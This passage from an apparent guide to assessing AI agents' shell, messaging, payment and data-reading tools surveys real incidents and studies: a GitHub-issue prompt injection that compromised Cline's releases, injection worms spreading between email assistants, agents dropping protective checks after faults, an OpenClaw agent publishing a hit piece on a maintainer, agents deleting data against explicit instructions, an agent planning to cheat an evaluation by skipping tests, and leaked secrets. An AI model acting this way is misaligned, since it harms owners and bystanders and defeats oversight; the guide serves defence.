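A shell is a program that runs typed commands on a computer. Like the travel firm's "Run code" tool, it lets an agent do whatever the machine's account permits, in all four categories of outbound action. If an agent has either one, the other tools in the inventory are only more convenient ways to take the same actions. For example, PocketOS's agent didn't need a tool for deleting volumes, because it could send a request directly to Railway's API with the token it had found.

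Restricting an agent's shell is also harder than it seems. In December 2025, the company behind the coding agent Cline set up an automated job in which Claude read incoming reports on GitHub and could run shell commands. Any GitHub user could file a report. The job had no permission to change Cline's code, but the company had not fully isolated it from the process that published new versions and held the publishing credentials. A researcher, Adnan Khan, reported the weakness on 1 January 2026. According to Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026), the company didn't act until Khan made it public on 9 February. It then removed the job within 30 minutes, but deleted the wrong token and left the exposed one active.

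On 17 February, somebody used that token to publish a version of Cline's command-line program that also installed OpenClaw, another AI agent. The release stayed up for about eight hours. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) relays an estimate of 4,000 downloads, which doesn't necessarily mean 4,000 machines. The harm was small because OpenClaw is a legitimate program and Cline found no theft of user data, but whoever published the release could have used the same access to install any program. Cline concluded that giving a model a shell while it reads untrusted input amounts to giving every GitHub user a shell. It will give future automated jobs of this kind read-only access.

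### When a protective step fails

Owners often require a protective step before an agent takes a risky action. *The Detour Is the Danger* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested what agents do when that step stops working. Seven models were given 12 tasks that required them to copy a file before changing it, scan a file before uploading it, or validate access before querying a database. The models did the tasks with everything working, with random faults, and with faults aimed at the protective service, in 756 runs altogether. The researchers judged the results by checking the files, uploads and queries rather than the agents' reports.

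After a targeted fault, agents went ahead without the protection in 41 of the 249 runs that ended normally. With random faults they did so in 9 of 247, although part of the gap reflects how often the agents met a fault. The rate with targeted faults was 22% for database runs, 18% for uploads and 10% for file changes. Across both kinds of fault, the agent still completed its task in 39 of the 50 unprotected runs, so an owner who checked only the finished work would not have noticed that the protection was missing.

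An attacker could exploit this without writing any instructions. Ma and colleagues give the example of someone who uses up a shared quota so that a company's file scanner stops responding while its upload service still works. Agents also skipped the protection in 84 of 251 runs without a fault. GPT-4.1 mini never dropped a protection after a fault, but in 25 of its 36 targeted runs it had ignored the protection from the start. DeepSeek Flash kept the protection in all 36.

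Telling the agent more clearly that the step had failed did not reliably fix the problem. In a second experiment with four models, agents planned to continue without protection in 68 runs even after receiving a verified message that the check had not succeeded. Enforcing the rule in ordinary code worked much better. In a third experiment, protection was lost 97 times in runs without enforcement and never in the 576 scheduled runs with it.

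Some agents gave up when their actions were blocked. When the protective service was failing, GPT-4o mini completed 9 of 35 tasks if the code only refused unsafe actions, and 21 of 33 if it also pointed to permitted alternatives. The enforcement covers only operations that pass through it, so an agent with an unrestricted shell could still bypass it.

Most of the models in the study were old or small by late 2026, so its percentages are a poor guide to how often a current agent would do this. An assessor can check a particular agent by switching off its backup or scanning service in a test environment and watching what the agent does.

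### Telling the faults apart in the records

The harness's log of tool calls is the natural place to start after an incident, but it answers only some of the questions:

| Fault | What the log of tool calls shows | What to compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong purpose | A normal call that no part of the job required | The owner's request, and the text the model read just before the call |
| Harmful arguments | The right kind of call on the wrong target | The file, record or server that the call actually reached |
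| Malicious or flawed tool | A normal call with a normal result | Records from the operating system, network or cloud provider, and the tool's code |
| Dropped protection | A failed step, then the risky action anyway | Evidence that the backup, scan or access check really happened |

In the 48,000-file deletion, a folder link obscured the difference between the target the call named and the one it reached, so the log should record both. Shell commands have a similar problem, because one call may start a script that makes thousands of changes and the log will contain only the script's name.

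The model's written reasoning can help show whether an action had a wrong purpose or a wrong argument. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) describes an OpenAI agent whose reasoning revealed a plan to cheat on an evaluation by skipping tests. Reasoning written before the action is stronger evidence than an explanation given afterwards. Replit's agent was wrong about whether Lemkin could recover the data, and the quickest way to check was to try the rollback.

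When a tool is malicious, investigators may learn little from either source, because the harmful code runs inside the tool and needs no further decision by the model. Cline's investigators instead traced the releases from the period of exposure to authorised build records and compared the contents of its command-line packages with the source code, file by file. They also learned not to rely on a dashboard, because the page they had used to check that no tokens were still active had not listed the exposed one.

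### Backups, staged changes and undo

Similar deletions have led to very different losses. On 4 November 2026, Claude deleted a syllabus and a year of lecture notes belonging to William Baude, a University of Chicago law professor who had asked it to renumber pages. Cross reports that Baude got everything back because Dropbox kept earlier versions where Claude could not reach them. By contrast, an agent with access to a television production's server reportedly wiped a finished season, erasing months of work, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*.

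A backup helps only if the agent's credentials can't delete it too. At PocketOS, the call that deleted the volume also made its backups appear to be gone. Railway had warned in its documentation that wiping a volume deletes its backups, though it also kept off-site copies for disasters. For each destructive tool, the assessor should ask which login can delete the backups and whether the agent could obtain it. The travel firm can restore deleted files on its shared drive for 30 days, but it may lose that option if the assistant's service account can also empty the deleted-files folder.

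Delayed deletion is an inexpensive way to deal with the most common accident. The data disappears from view at once, but the service keeps it for a set time, 48 hours in Railway's case. This works for a missing database, which people notice within minutes. It is less useful for a few altered bookings that nobody looks at until the following week. For those, the firm needs older versions of the data and a record of what changed.

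Staging prevents losses by holding the agent's changes in a separate area until a person has seen what they would do and approved them. Railway already offered staging when PocketOS lost its database, but the agent's request went through an API that bypassed it. Extra safeguards need not interrupt users constantly. In tests on 112 routine tasks, *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that a file system designed for agents required less input from users than the usual setup, with the same success rate.

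Even a complete restoration can involve lost time and work. PocketOS got all its data back, but its customers in the car-rental business had already spent more than a day with a disrupted system. The travel firm should run a trial restoration before it needs a real one, and record the time and work lost in the inventory's "undo" column.

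## Sending email, messages and posts in the owner's name

Backups cannot undo a message that somebody has already read. Some services let a sender withdraw a message within a few seconds or delete a chat post later, but neither helps once somebody has acted on the message.

Recipients also have little reason to be suspicious. Mail from the bookings address comes from the firm's real account, so a filter that looks for forged senders will let it through, and a customer who checks the address will find it correct. The customer may suffer most of any harm the message does, although they never chose to deal with an agent. When ChatGPT gained access to Apple's Messages app in August 2026, Sataua (2026), in *ChatGPT can now search years of your texts*, reported that security experts worried most about the people who had never opted in.

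More agents can now send messages without a person pressing Send. Anthropic's Gmail connector for Claude could previously draft emails but not send them, but since August 2026 it can also send replies, as 9to5Google reported.

### Fraud from a genuine address

Many customer-service chatbots can email visitors a transcript of their conversation. Inti De Ceukelaire, of the security company Intigriti, found that some of them did not properly check who was requesting the transcript. This let him make a company send what amounted to a phishing email to somebody else from its own support address (Heaton, 2026, *Your chatbot can email people on your behalf. Who checked that?*).

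A researcher carried out this attack and reported what he found. He tested such chatbots over a few weekends and earned more than $50,000 in bug bounties, the rewards companies pay for reported flaws. The chatbot had permission to compose a message and send it from the support mailbox. A transcript feature needs much less permission, because it only has to send a copy of the conversation to the verified customer's own address.

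An agent that reads incoming mail can also mistake a stranger for a colleague. For *Phishing for Lobsters* (2026), the security company Varonis built a test agent on OpenClaw, a popular personal assistant agent, and gave it a Gmail inbox, a browser and a shell. In two of four tests, someone posing as a colleague got the agent to email confidential data to an outside address. The agent failed both tests even when instructed to verify senders. It did recognise and refuse a malicious request for account access. Varonis concludes that agents are better than many people at spotting technical signs of phishing but worse at judging whether a colleague would ask for something.

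The tests did not cover phishing sent from the agent's account to other people, but Varonis warns of it because mail from a trusted corporate account gets past both filters and human suspicion. An agent that accepts a stranger as the team leader might well pass on the stranger's request to the accounts department, where it would arrive as internal mail.

### Posts that reach the wrong people

*Your team's AI assistants are already signed in to work* (Heaton, 2026) describes a personal "CFO" agent that Shane Mac, who runs a software company, set up to send him a monthly report on his own bank accounts. He told it to report only to him, in a group chat called "My Personal Exec Team". On its first monthly run, the agent instead posted his balance, savings and biggest expenses in the "Exec-team" channel of his company's Slack.

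No attacker was involved. Mac had given his CFO agent read-only access to his bank accounts, but it also had access to his work Slack, because he had connected Slack to another of his agents and all of them shared the same connections. An inventory of the CFO agent's intended tools would have missed Slack. Mac disconnected everything afterwards.

A public post can do more damage, and can harm someone with no connection to the owner. In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent using the name MJ Rathbun submitted a code change to matplotlib, a widely used library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the request. The project requires a human who can show that they understand any new code (Shambaugh, quoted in Daring Fireball, *An OpenClaw AI Agent Wrote and Published a Hit Piece*, 2026). The agent responded with a link to a blog post it had written accusing Shambaugh of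 prejudice (Willison, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, 2026). It later apologised, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue OpenClaw AI wrote and published 'hit piece' on a Python developer*.

The person running the agent came forward anonymously and described it as a social experiment, according to a follow-up by Shambaugh that Longterm Wiki reproduces. Nothing in that account suggests that an outsider steered the agent. The agent ran on an isolated virtual machine, with its own accounts and the ability to publish. The isolation protected the operator's personal data but not Shambaugh. The operator kept the agent running for six days after the post. An assessor who considered only the risk to the owner would have rated this setup as fairly safe.

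### Commitments the owner did not intend

An accurate, polite message can still cause trouble. Suppose a customer asks the travel firm whether last month's price still holds, and the assistant says yes. The firm must then honour the price or argue with the customer. Whether the reply is legally binding depends on the country and the wording, but the customer can point out that it came from the firm's own address.

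The public cases so far are milder. In August 2026, Katie Jacobs Stanton, founder of Moxxie Ventures, reported that the personal assistant Instinct had sent an email from her account without checking with her. *Incident 1674* in the AI Incident Database describes the email as innocuous and mentions no attacker. According to SC Media, Instinct works through users' email, messaging, calendars, audio, location and screen data. Stanton disconnected her email, and Instinct's operator said it had made changes to prevent some actions.

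Hindustan Times' *ChatGPT allegedly sends email to FBI without user's consent, sparking outrage online* (2026) reports a user's claim that ChatGPT emailed the FBI from their linked Gmail account without permission. This rests on the user's word, so it is weak evidence about how ChatGPT behaves. But it shows why a second email may not undo some messages, since an agency that receives a report may have to investigate it.

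Agents can also make commitments without writing anything. Anthropic's *Use Google Workspace connectors* lists accepting and declining calendar invitations among Claude's capabilities, so the inventory should record the calendar as an outbound tool.

### Messages that carry instructions to other agents

If the recipient of a message also uses an agent, text that misled the first agent may mislead the second. In 2023, Greshake and colleagues described a worm that spreads this way. In March 2024, Ben Nassi, Stav Cohen and Ron Bitton demonstrated one in a laboratory and named it Morris-II, after a worm that spread across the internet in 1988. It worked because an email assistant stored the mail it received, used that mail when writing later replies, and sent those replies to other people whose assistants did the same.

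*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarises the updated results. The researchers used 2,000 messages from 20 employees of Enron, the collapsed energy company whose email became public. In one configuration, about one in five messages generated by a compromised assistant compromised another assistant. In a chain of 20 assistants, the attack kept working almost every time with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but its success rate fell to 64% with Gemini 1.5 Pro. The study showed that a worm could spread between assistants in this way, but nobody had seen one on public email systems.

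Later demonstrations involved commercial products and newer models. TechRadar's *This 'ZombieAgent' zero click vulnerability allows for silent account takeover* reports that the security company Radware found a flaw in ChatGPT's connections to outside services that let an attack spread like a worm. OpenAI patched it on 16 December 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that GPT-Red, its automated system for finding attacks, had produced prompt injections that agents copied into their own emails and files. CBINEWS's *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026) reports that OpenAI found the injections in June, and that the vulnerable models included GPT-5.5 and a model based on GPT-5.4-mini. *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) notes that OpenAI observed no effect outside simulated tool calls. OpenAI is training future models to resist such injections.

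People have already tried to steer others' agents on Moltbook, a social network where agents read and write posts. *Lessons from Moltbook* (Institute for Security and Technology) cites researchers who found prompt injections there and traced most of them to a single malicious actor. This is evidence that one person reached many agents, but not that text spread from agent to agent by itself. According to Tenable, Moltbook's instructions required human approval for messaging but not for most other functions, so a control on private messages alone would not have covered posts. Agents may also communicate through sites that nobody intended for them, and *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports one such case.

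It is well established that an injection can spread itself from agent to agent, but these sources don't document a case among real users' agents. The travel firm probably can't find out how many of its suppliers and customers have agents that read its mail, so it should assume that some do.

### Deleting mail and creating rules

A mailbox tool can do harm without sending anything. Anthropic's *Gmail* lists more than 20 tools, of which only three send mail (send, reply and forward). Others move messages to the trash, mark them as spam or create filters.

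The best-known accident happened in February 2026. Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, asked an OpenClaw agent to suggest which emails to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". The agent deleted more than 200 emails, TechBriefly (2026) reports. Yue could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer it was on.

This was an error, and it happened even though Yue had first run the agent on a test inbox, where it worked well for weeks. Her real inbox was much larger, and the session exceeded the amount of text the model could take in at once. The harness then compressed the earlier text to make room. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* describes this process, called context compaction. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542*, Yue said that her instruction was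 lost in that step and that repeated commands to stop did not work.

The login still allowed deletion, just as a code freeze that is only an instruction leaves an agent able to make changes. A tool that could label messages but not delete them would have done the job Yue wanted. The case also shows why a trial on a small inbox is poor preparation for a large one, and why the owner needs a way to stop the agent that doesn't depend on the model. Gmail users can do this by deleting the agent's connection in their Google account settings.

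Filters and forwarding rules should be assessed separately because they keep working after the agent has stopped. A rule that archives every message containing the word "complaint" could hide a problem for months, and one that forwards invoices to an outsider would leak every new invoice. The mail service and the tool determine what a rule can do, so the assessor should test the rules directly. After any test or incident, the assessor should also compare the mailbox's current rules with an earlier list, because restoring deleted messages does not remove a bad rule.

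### Drafts, recipient lists and sending limits

Three controls apply specifically to messaging:

| Control | What it prevents | What still gets through | Work for the owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent writes drafts and a person sends them | Messages that the reader recognises as wrong | Mistakes the reader overlooks; text hidden from human readers | Reading every message |
| The agent can write only to a fixed list of recipients | Messages to strangers and to unlisted channels | Harmful messages to people on the list | Adding and removing contacts |
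| The agent can send only a set number of messages | Mass phishing and fast spread | Any single harmful message | Little, until a busy day reaches the limit |

Having a person check every draft covers the most cases but takes the most time. If the travel firm's assistant writes 60 emails a day and each takes 30 seconds to check, the checking takes half an hour a day. The person doing it may also stop reading carefully after a few hundred good drafts.

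Requiring approval before sending is a weaker safeguard than giving the agent a tool that can only write drafts. By default, Claude asks before it sends, replies to or forwards an email. In Auto mode, Anthropic says, Claude can act without asking unless an automated check flags the action, and the check can miss risky actions. The Google connection includes permission to send in both modes, so the safeguard depends on Anthropic's software and the user's settings. OpenAI's plugin for Apple Messages also asks for approval, but PhoneArena reports that OpenAI has acknowledged a defect that lets certain tasks send messages without it.

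Fixed recipient lists suit agents with a narrow job. Mac's finance agent needed a list with one entry, which would have taken a minute to set up and would have kept his bank balance out of Slack. iClarified's *ChatGPT for Mac Adds Apple Messages Plugin* (2026) describes a similar control in the same Messages plugin, a standing permission that covers one chat. The travel firm would find a strict list tedious because new customers write every day. In such cases, Varonis suggests blocking messages to addresses the agent has not written to before, or having a person approve the first message to each. Staff should decide which addresses count as known, because otherwise a stranger would qualify after exchanging one harmless email with the agent.

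A sending limit would not have helped Mac, Stanton or Shambaugh, because one message or post was enough in each case. Limits matter more for phishing campaigns and for attacks that spread between agents. If one message in five compromises another assistant, as in the 2024 configuration, an outbreak grows only when each compromised assistant sends an average of more than five messages to assistants that are equally vulnerable and not yet compromised. Messages add up until somebody notices the compromise, so a limit of five a day still allows 35 in a week.

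Owners may have to set such a limit themselves. The only limit Anthropic mentions for its Google connectors is Google's own quota on API requests, which isn't based on how much mail a particular firm normally sends. The travel firm could at first set the limit at the number of emails it sends on its busiest ordinary day, and have the harness hold any beyond that as drafts.

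## Purchases and payments

The travel firm's assistant can pay any seller up to 2,000 euros with the company card. Suppose an employee asks it to buy an office printer for less than 300 euros. The assistant has to choose a seller, fill a basket, get authorisation and pay, and somebody may later have to dispute the charge. An attacker can interfere at every step, and sometimes someone other than the firm bears the loss.

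| Step | What an attacker could influence | Who loses, at least at first |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a seller | Which shops look genuine, cheap or popular | The firm, and honest shops that miss the sale |
| Filling the basket | The model, the quantity, any extras | The firm |
| Authorising | What the assistant asks a person to approve | The firm |
| Paying | The account or wallet that receives the money | The firm, and often for good |
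| Disputing | The evidence, for example if a buyer falsely blames the agent for a purchase they wanted | The shop, the bank or the firm |

### Choosing a seller

A fake shop takes the money and sends nothing. On a marketplace, a real seller can do much the same with a false listing. *BazaarBench* (2026), which tests agents that trade on behalf of private buyers and sellers, includes sellers who list items they don't own, overstate an item's condition or promise one item to several buyers. A buyer's agent can't inspect the item, so it relies on descriptions, photos and ratings supplied by strangers.

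Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), mostly from Microsoft, studied this step in simulated markets in *Magentic Marketplace*. Some agents bought for customers, and others sold for restaurants or building contractors. The buying agents could search, exchange messages, receive offers and pay. The smaller market had 33 customers and 99 businesses, and the larger had 100 customers and 300 businesses. The researchers ran each experiment five times.

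The score for each purchase was U = V × F − P. V is the value of a suitable purchase to the customer, set at twice the average price of the items. F is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 if it misses any, and P is the price paid. If the average price is $12, a suitable meal at $12 scores 12. An unsuitable one at $10 scores −10, so a badly chosen seller leaves the customer worse off than buying nothing.

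Some businesses then added false awards, invented reviews, scare stories about competitors or prompt injections to their descriptions. These had almost no effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash also resisted them well, although a strong injection had some effect on Gemini. Injections often made GPT-4o and two small open models send every payment to the dishonest business. False awards and reviews also led the two open models to send it more payments.

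With every model, the buying agents strongly favoured whichever business made the first offer, choosing it 60% to 100% of the time. Sonnet 4.5, the hardest to manipulate, took the first offer every time in some conditions. Bansal and colleagues put the advantage of being first at 10 to 30 times, although it was only 4.5 times when GPT-4.1 chose contractors. A bad seller could exploit this without deception, just by answering quickly.

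Raising the number of search results from 3 to 100 in the larger restaurant market reduced total customer welfare by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning, and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. A simple remedy is to have the harness hold offers until a set number have arrived, then pass them to the model together in random order.

The simulated market had no memory, so sellers had no reputation to protect or exploit. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) examined a market with reputation scores, where nobody had told the selling agents to cheat. When the researchers probed the agents' intentions, every seller planned to cheat near the end, when a bad rating could no longer hurt it. About 16% planned to exploit delays in the ratings. These figures measure plans rather than money lost, but they are a reason not to treat good ratings as proof that the next sale is safe.

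### Filling the basket

Once the assistant is on a shopping site, other people's text can still change what it buys. *Who Pays the Price?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a working copy of an online shop. It mainly studied attackers who could write only reviews, ratings and product details, as ordinary reviewers and sellers can. Two browser agents, each running on GPT-5 and on Gemini 2.5 Flash, went through 264 attack cases in 3,168 runs.

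Indirect injections achieved the attacker's goal in 42% to 69% of attempts, a measure called the attack success rate. Attacks on the user, such as unwanted purchases, altered orders and leaked personal details, worked about half the time and usually didn't stop the agent from completing the original task. The travel firm would miss these attacks if it checked only that the printer had arrived.

Attacks on other sellers, such as distorted reviews, malicious cancellations and inflated orders, succeeded most often. The victims are businesses that may never have dealt with the agent's owner.

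An attacker can also make the agent overpay without breaking any rule. In one example from *AgentLAB* (2026), a shopping agent saw items for about $14 but chose one for $49.99 after reading sales talk planted in the search results and product pages. A single example doesn't show how often this happens. In the travel firm's case, similar text could lead the assistant to buy a 299-euro printer instead of a 150-euro one, and the 300-euro limit would not stop it. The harness could catch this by recording the price of the cheapest suitable offer and asking a person to approve anything well above it.

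GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash were old by late 2026, and newer models may do better. But one model's results are a poor guide to another's, as the differences between models in Microsoft's market show. Wang and colleagues have published their cases and code, so an assessor can run them on the model the agent uses.

### What the buyer signs

Payment companies have put most of their effort into the authorising step. The simplest approach is to ask a person to approve every purchase. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) describes a service that requires a security check for each purchase, launched in November for US subscribers to ChatGPT Pro. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet With Amex, Mastercard and Visa* (2026) explains that the user reviews the items, the total and the card, then approves with a fingerprint or face scan. The card network supplies a substitute card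 number, so neither the agent nor the shop sees the real one.

This protects the card details and stops purchases that the user recognises as wrong, but it would not stop a purchase from a fake shop with a plausible name. Reuters' *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet, Letting AI Agents Pay for Purchases* (2026) reports that OpenAI also expects users eventually to delegate purchases within spending limits, categories or time periods. With such delegation, the shop and the bank need other evidence of what the user agreed to.

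Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) uses digital signatures. Only the holder of a secret key can produce such a signature, and the signature no longer matches if anyone alters the signed text. In AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the shop first signs the contents of the basket. The agent then prepares two mandates, which are signed statements of permission: a Checkout Mandate for the items and a Payment Mandate for paying for that particular basket.

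If the user is present, they see the final basket on a screen whose software must not use a language model, and they sign both mandates. Otherwise, they sign "open" mandates in advance, which set constraints on the purchase and identify the agent's key, and the agent later signs the final mandates. The shop checks the basket against the constraints, and the company that supplies the card credential checks the payment. AP2 requires both checks to run in ordinary code because it treats the agent as a potential attacker.

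| Who signs | What they sign | What the signature does not prove |
|---|---|---|
| The shop | The contents of the basket | That the shop is honest or has the printer |
| The user, at the time | The final basket and payment | That the user read them carefully |
| The user, in advance | Constraints and the agent's key | That the constraints capture what the user wanted |
| The agent | The final basket and payment | That nobody steered its choice |

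Under the AP2 specification, a shop may accept a signature because the agent's provider is on a trusted list, rather than because the user signed with their own key, so the assessor should find out whose key is in use. To prevent several purchases on one permission, AP2 also forbids an agent to present another open mandate unless the shop or payment company has rejected the previous one. This rule relies on the agent to comply, though AP2 treats the agent as untrusted, so a test should show whether the card company would refuse the second purchase.

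Mastercard developed a compatible scheme, Verifiable Intent, with Google. In *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product*, Fourez (2026) says the scheme links the cardholder's identity, their instructions and the resulting purchase in one tamper-resistant record. Each party sees only the details it needs. When no person is present, the shop can use the record to decide whether to ask for confirmation. Mastercard announced in March that it would build the scheme into Agent Pay, its service for agents' purchases. Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent (VI)* labels the specification as draft version 0.1.

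AP2 is also at an early stage, so an owner can't assume that a purchase will come with a mandate. Google donated the protocol in April 2026 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets sign-in standards, and Lumar's *AP2* still listed only early pilots in late July.

Wagman (2026) points out in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?* that a signature can't prove that the agent understood the user's preferences or was free of outside incentives. In Hardy's terms, even a perfect mandate only narrows the authority of the deputy (the agent), and someone can still confuse the deputy within those limits.

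### Changed bank details and irreversible transfers

Many business payments don't involve a shop. Suppose an attacker posing as a regular supplier emails the small firm's invoicing agent to announce a new bank account. If the agent updates the supplier's record and pays the next invoice, the money will go to the wrong recipient, even though the amount, the invoice and the login are all correct. The firm will still owe the supplier.

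Mandates offer little help here yet, because the initial version of AP2 covers card payments and leaves bank transfers and digital currencies for later. The firm can instead restrict the agent to paying accounts on a list that the agent cannot edit. Before changing the list, an employee should call the supplier on a number the firm already had, since the one in the email may belong to the attacker.

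Cryptocurrency is riskier still, because no bank or card network can reverse a confirmed transfer, so the owner gets the money back only if the recipient returns it. Stein found that the number of public MCP servers that can make payments rose more than thirtyfold, with a trend towards tools that let agents pay directly in cryptocurrency. The count is approximate, since human checkers agreed with a model's classification of payment tools 83% of the time (kappa 0.42). It also measures which tools developers publish rather than how much they are used. Tools for business, finance and customer service made up 18% of all the tools but only about 4% of downloads.

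Even so, criminals have an obvious reason to target such agents, and the sites Zscaler found in July contained text meant to trigger this kind of payment. An owner who needs an agent to pay in cryptocurrency can give it a separate wallet with a small balance. The agent can then lose only what the wallet holds, plus any automatic top-ups.

### The largest loss under a card limit

The travel firm's current limit of 2,000 euros applies to each call, so it doesn't cap the total. Suppose the firm asks its card issuer to enforce limits of 300 euros per purchase and 900 euros per day. Suppose also that an attacker gains control of the assistant's purchases at 18:00 on a Friday, and a colleague notices at 09:00 on Monday.

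Only 63 hours have passed, but they fall on four calendar days. If the daily allowance resets at midnight, the attacker can spend 900 euros on each of those days:

4 days × 900 euros = 3,600 euros, in 12 purchases of 300 euros.

If the issuer instead counts spending over any 24 hours, the attacker can use the allowance three times, at the start and again after 24 and 48 hours, for a total of 2,700 euros. If someone read an alert on Friday evening and could block the card at once, the loss would stay at 900 euros. A monthly limit of 2,000 euros would cap the loss at that amount even if nobody looked until Monday.

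If the only limit were 300 euros per purchase, the attacker could keep buying until the card ran out of credit. The calculation also assumes one card, so if the assistant can use a second card or a shop account with saved payment details, the firm has to add the limits together. To buy the printer, a single-use card with a 300-euro limit would be safer than any of these arrangements.

Card networks are starting to offer controls for agents' purchases. Visa's arrangement with OpenAI, announced in June, lets users cap spending, restrict merchants and require approval, according to Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (2026). The arrangement also ties each substitute card number to a particular agent, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI plugs Visa into ChatGPT so AI agents can shop and pay*. This should make a stolen number less useful elsewhere.

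### Who pays for a wrong purchase

Some of the rules on who bears a loss are fairly settled. If an item bought by an agent arrives broken, OpenAI says that buyers who used its wallet keep their card's existing protections for eligible disputes. Fortune (2026) reports that Visa will ask, as usual, whether the consumer intended to make the purchase and whether the merchant processed it correctly. The agent can't be liable under existing US law, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes* (2026), so any loss has to fall on a person or a company.

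Liability is hard to assign when the user authorised a purchase and the shop delivered it, but it wasn't what the user asked for. Wagman's example is an agent that is given a $5,000 holiday budget and books nonrefundable flights for the wrong weekend. The loss could fall on the user, the agent's provider, the shop, the platform that ranked the offers or the payment company, and there is no rule yet for choosing among them. Wagman suggests asking who could have prevented the harm at the lowest cost. When card companies introduced chip cards, they similarly made whichever party had not adopted the chip bear certain fraud losses.

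PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) reports that a New York enforcement attorney argued in November that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions. In December, PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026) reported that the state was examining whether major banks unfairly shift losses to customers who let agents into their accounts. Neither the attorney's argument nor California's inquiry gives owners a rule they can rely on.

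The type of card also matters, because US shoppers have different grounds for disputing credit and debit card payments. Much of this protection is for consumers, so a business should read its card contract before giving an agent the card. It should also keep the original request, the offers the agent saw, any mandate and the final basket. A card statement will show that the travel firm paid 299 euros for a printer, but not that an employee had asked for a cheaper one.

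## Reading databases, files and the web, and how data gets out

If the travel firm's assistant pays the wrong seller, the firm may be able to dispute the charge, but it can't undo the leak of a customer's passport number to a stranger. Owners often give agents wide permission to read because reading changes nothing in their own systems. In the travel firm's inventory, three of the assistant's tools are marked "Nothing to undo" in the last column, and those three can reach most of the firm's private data.

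A leak takes two steps, and an owner can limit both. The agent reads something private, and the data then reaches a place where an unauthorised person can see it. Security specialists call the second step exfiltration.

### Seeing more than the requester may see

Suppose a temporary worker asks the assistant what the sales manager earns. The worker's account can't open the payroll folder, but the assistant's service account can, because an administrator has widened its access. The drive checks the service account's permission and returns the file. The worker then gets an answer unless the model happens to judge the question improper. Hardy's compiler failed in the same way.

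Shared credentials of this kind are common. *AI agents inherit employee access, and nobody's watching how they use it* (Markovic, 2026) reports data that the company Nudge Security gathered from its customers' systems. Agents that employees build inside project trackers, customer databases and automation tools often run on the login of whoever created them. If a sales manager builds such an agent and shares it with the team, everyone on the team can ask it for data that only the manager is allowed to see. The logs show the manager's name, so nobody can easily tell which actions the agent took. The agent may also keep its access after the manager changes jobs.

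Among organisations with at least one agent, the median organisation had seven and about 44% had more than ten. Nudge's customers may not be typical, so these figures are only a rough guide for other organisations. The assessor should ask every department which agents it uses, because an agent that runs inside a project tracker won't appear on any list of programs installed on company computers.

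A search index can cause the same problem. An agent can't open thousands of files each time somebody asks a question, so the owner's software copies the files' text into an index beforehand. If the indexing program can open everything and doesn't record who may read each file, a search will return payroll passages to anyone. Even if the index records permissions, they may be out of date. If a manager restricts a folder on Monday and the index doesn't refresh until Sunday, the agent can keep quoting that folder all week.

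Even an accurate index can reveal too much. Most companies have files that all staff can open only because somebody chose the wrong sharing setting. This did little harm while people had to know where to look, but an agent that searches by meaning may find such a file the first time somebody asks about its subject.

Many business applications log in to their database with a single account and use their own code to decide what each person sees. A customer website, for example, adds a condition to every query that limits the results to the signed-in customer's bookings. When an agent writes the query, the model may leave out the condition or use a customer number it found in an email. The travel firm's lookup tool uses one login for the whole customer table, so the database would return the wrong person's details without an error.

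With per-user rules, the database filters out other customers' records itself, whatever query the model wrote. The harness passes the customer's identity to the database, and that identity has to come from the customer's sign-in. If the model supplies it as an argument, anyone who can steer the model can choose whose records to read.

### Collecting more than the task needs

An agent can also read too much data on behalf of someone who is authorized to see it. Whatever the agent reads goes into the prompt, which the harness sends to the model's provider unless the owner runs the model in-house. The harness may also save the data in a session log, and later tool calls can send it to other systems.

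*'I leaked secrets'* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a coding assistant that read all of the computer's environment variables when it could not find its configuration file during a routine code review. These variables are named settings that the operating system passes to programs. Developers often keep passwords in them, and the assistant exposed live ones. Over ten sessions it repeatedly read whole configuration files, and it later reported that it had leaked production passwords and access tokens for a human-resources system.

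This happened without an outside attacker. The assistant was looking for one file but had permission to read every setting. It would have exposed much less if its tool had returned only single settings by name, or if its account had been unable to reach live passwords. The evidence for the details is fairly thin. TechRadar tags the article with a product of the security company NordLayer, and an agent's account of its own mistake can be wrong, as Replit's was.

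Passwords that an agent handles can end up in public code. Claude Code keeps a file of commands that the user has approved, so that it doesn't have to ask again. If an approved command contains a password, so does the file, and users have published such files along with their code. The Hacker News' *Claude Code's “Don't Ask Again” File Exposes Passwords and Keys* (2026) reports that the security company Apiiro found 2,539 credentials in 1,994 public repositories.

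GitGuardian, which scans public code, found that in 2025 code changes co-authored by AI assistants were twice as likely to contain secrets as other changes, according to SC Media's *AI coding assistants twice as likely to leak secrets*. The assistants may not cause the whole difference, because people may use them more often on new projects that connect to many outside services and so need more keys.

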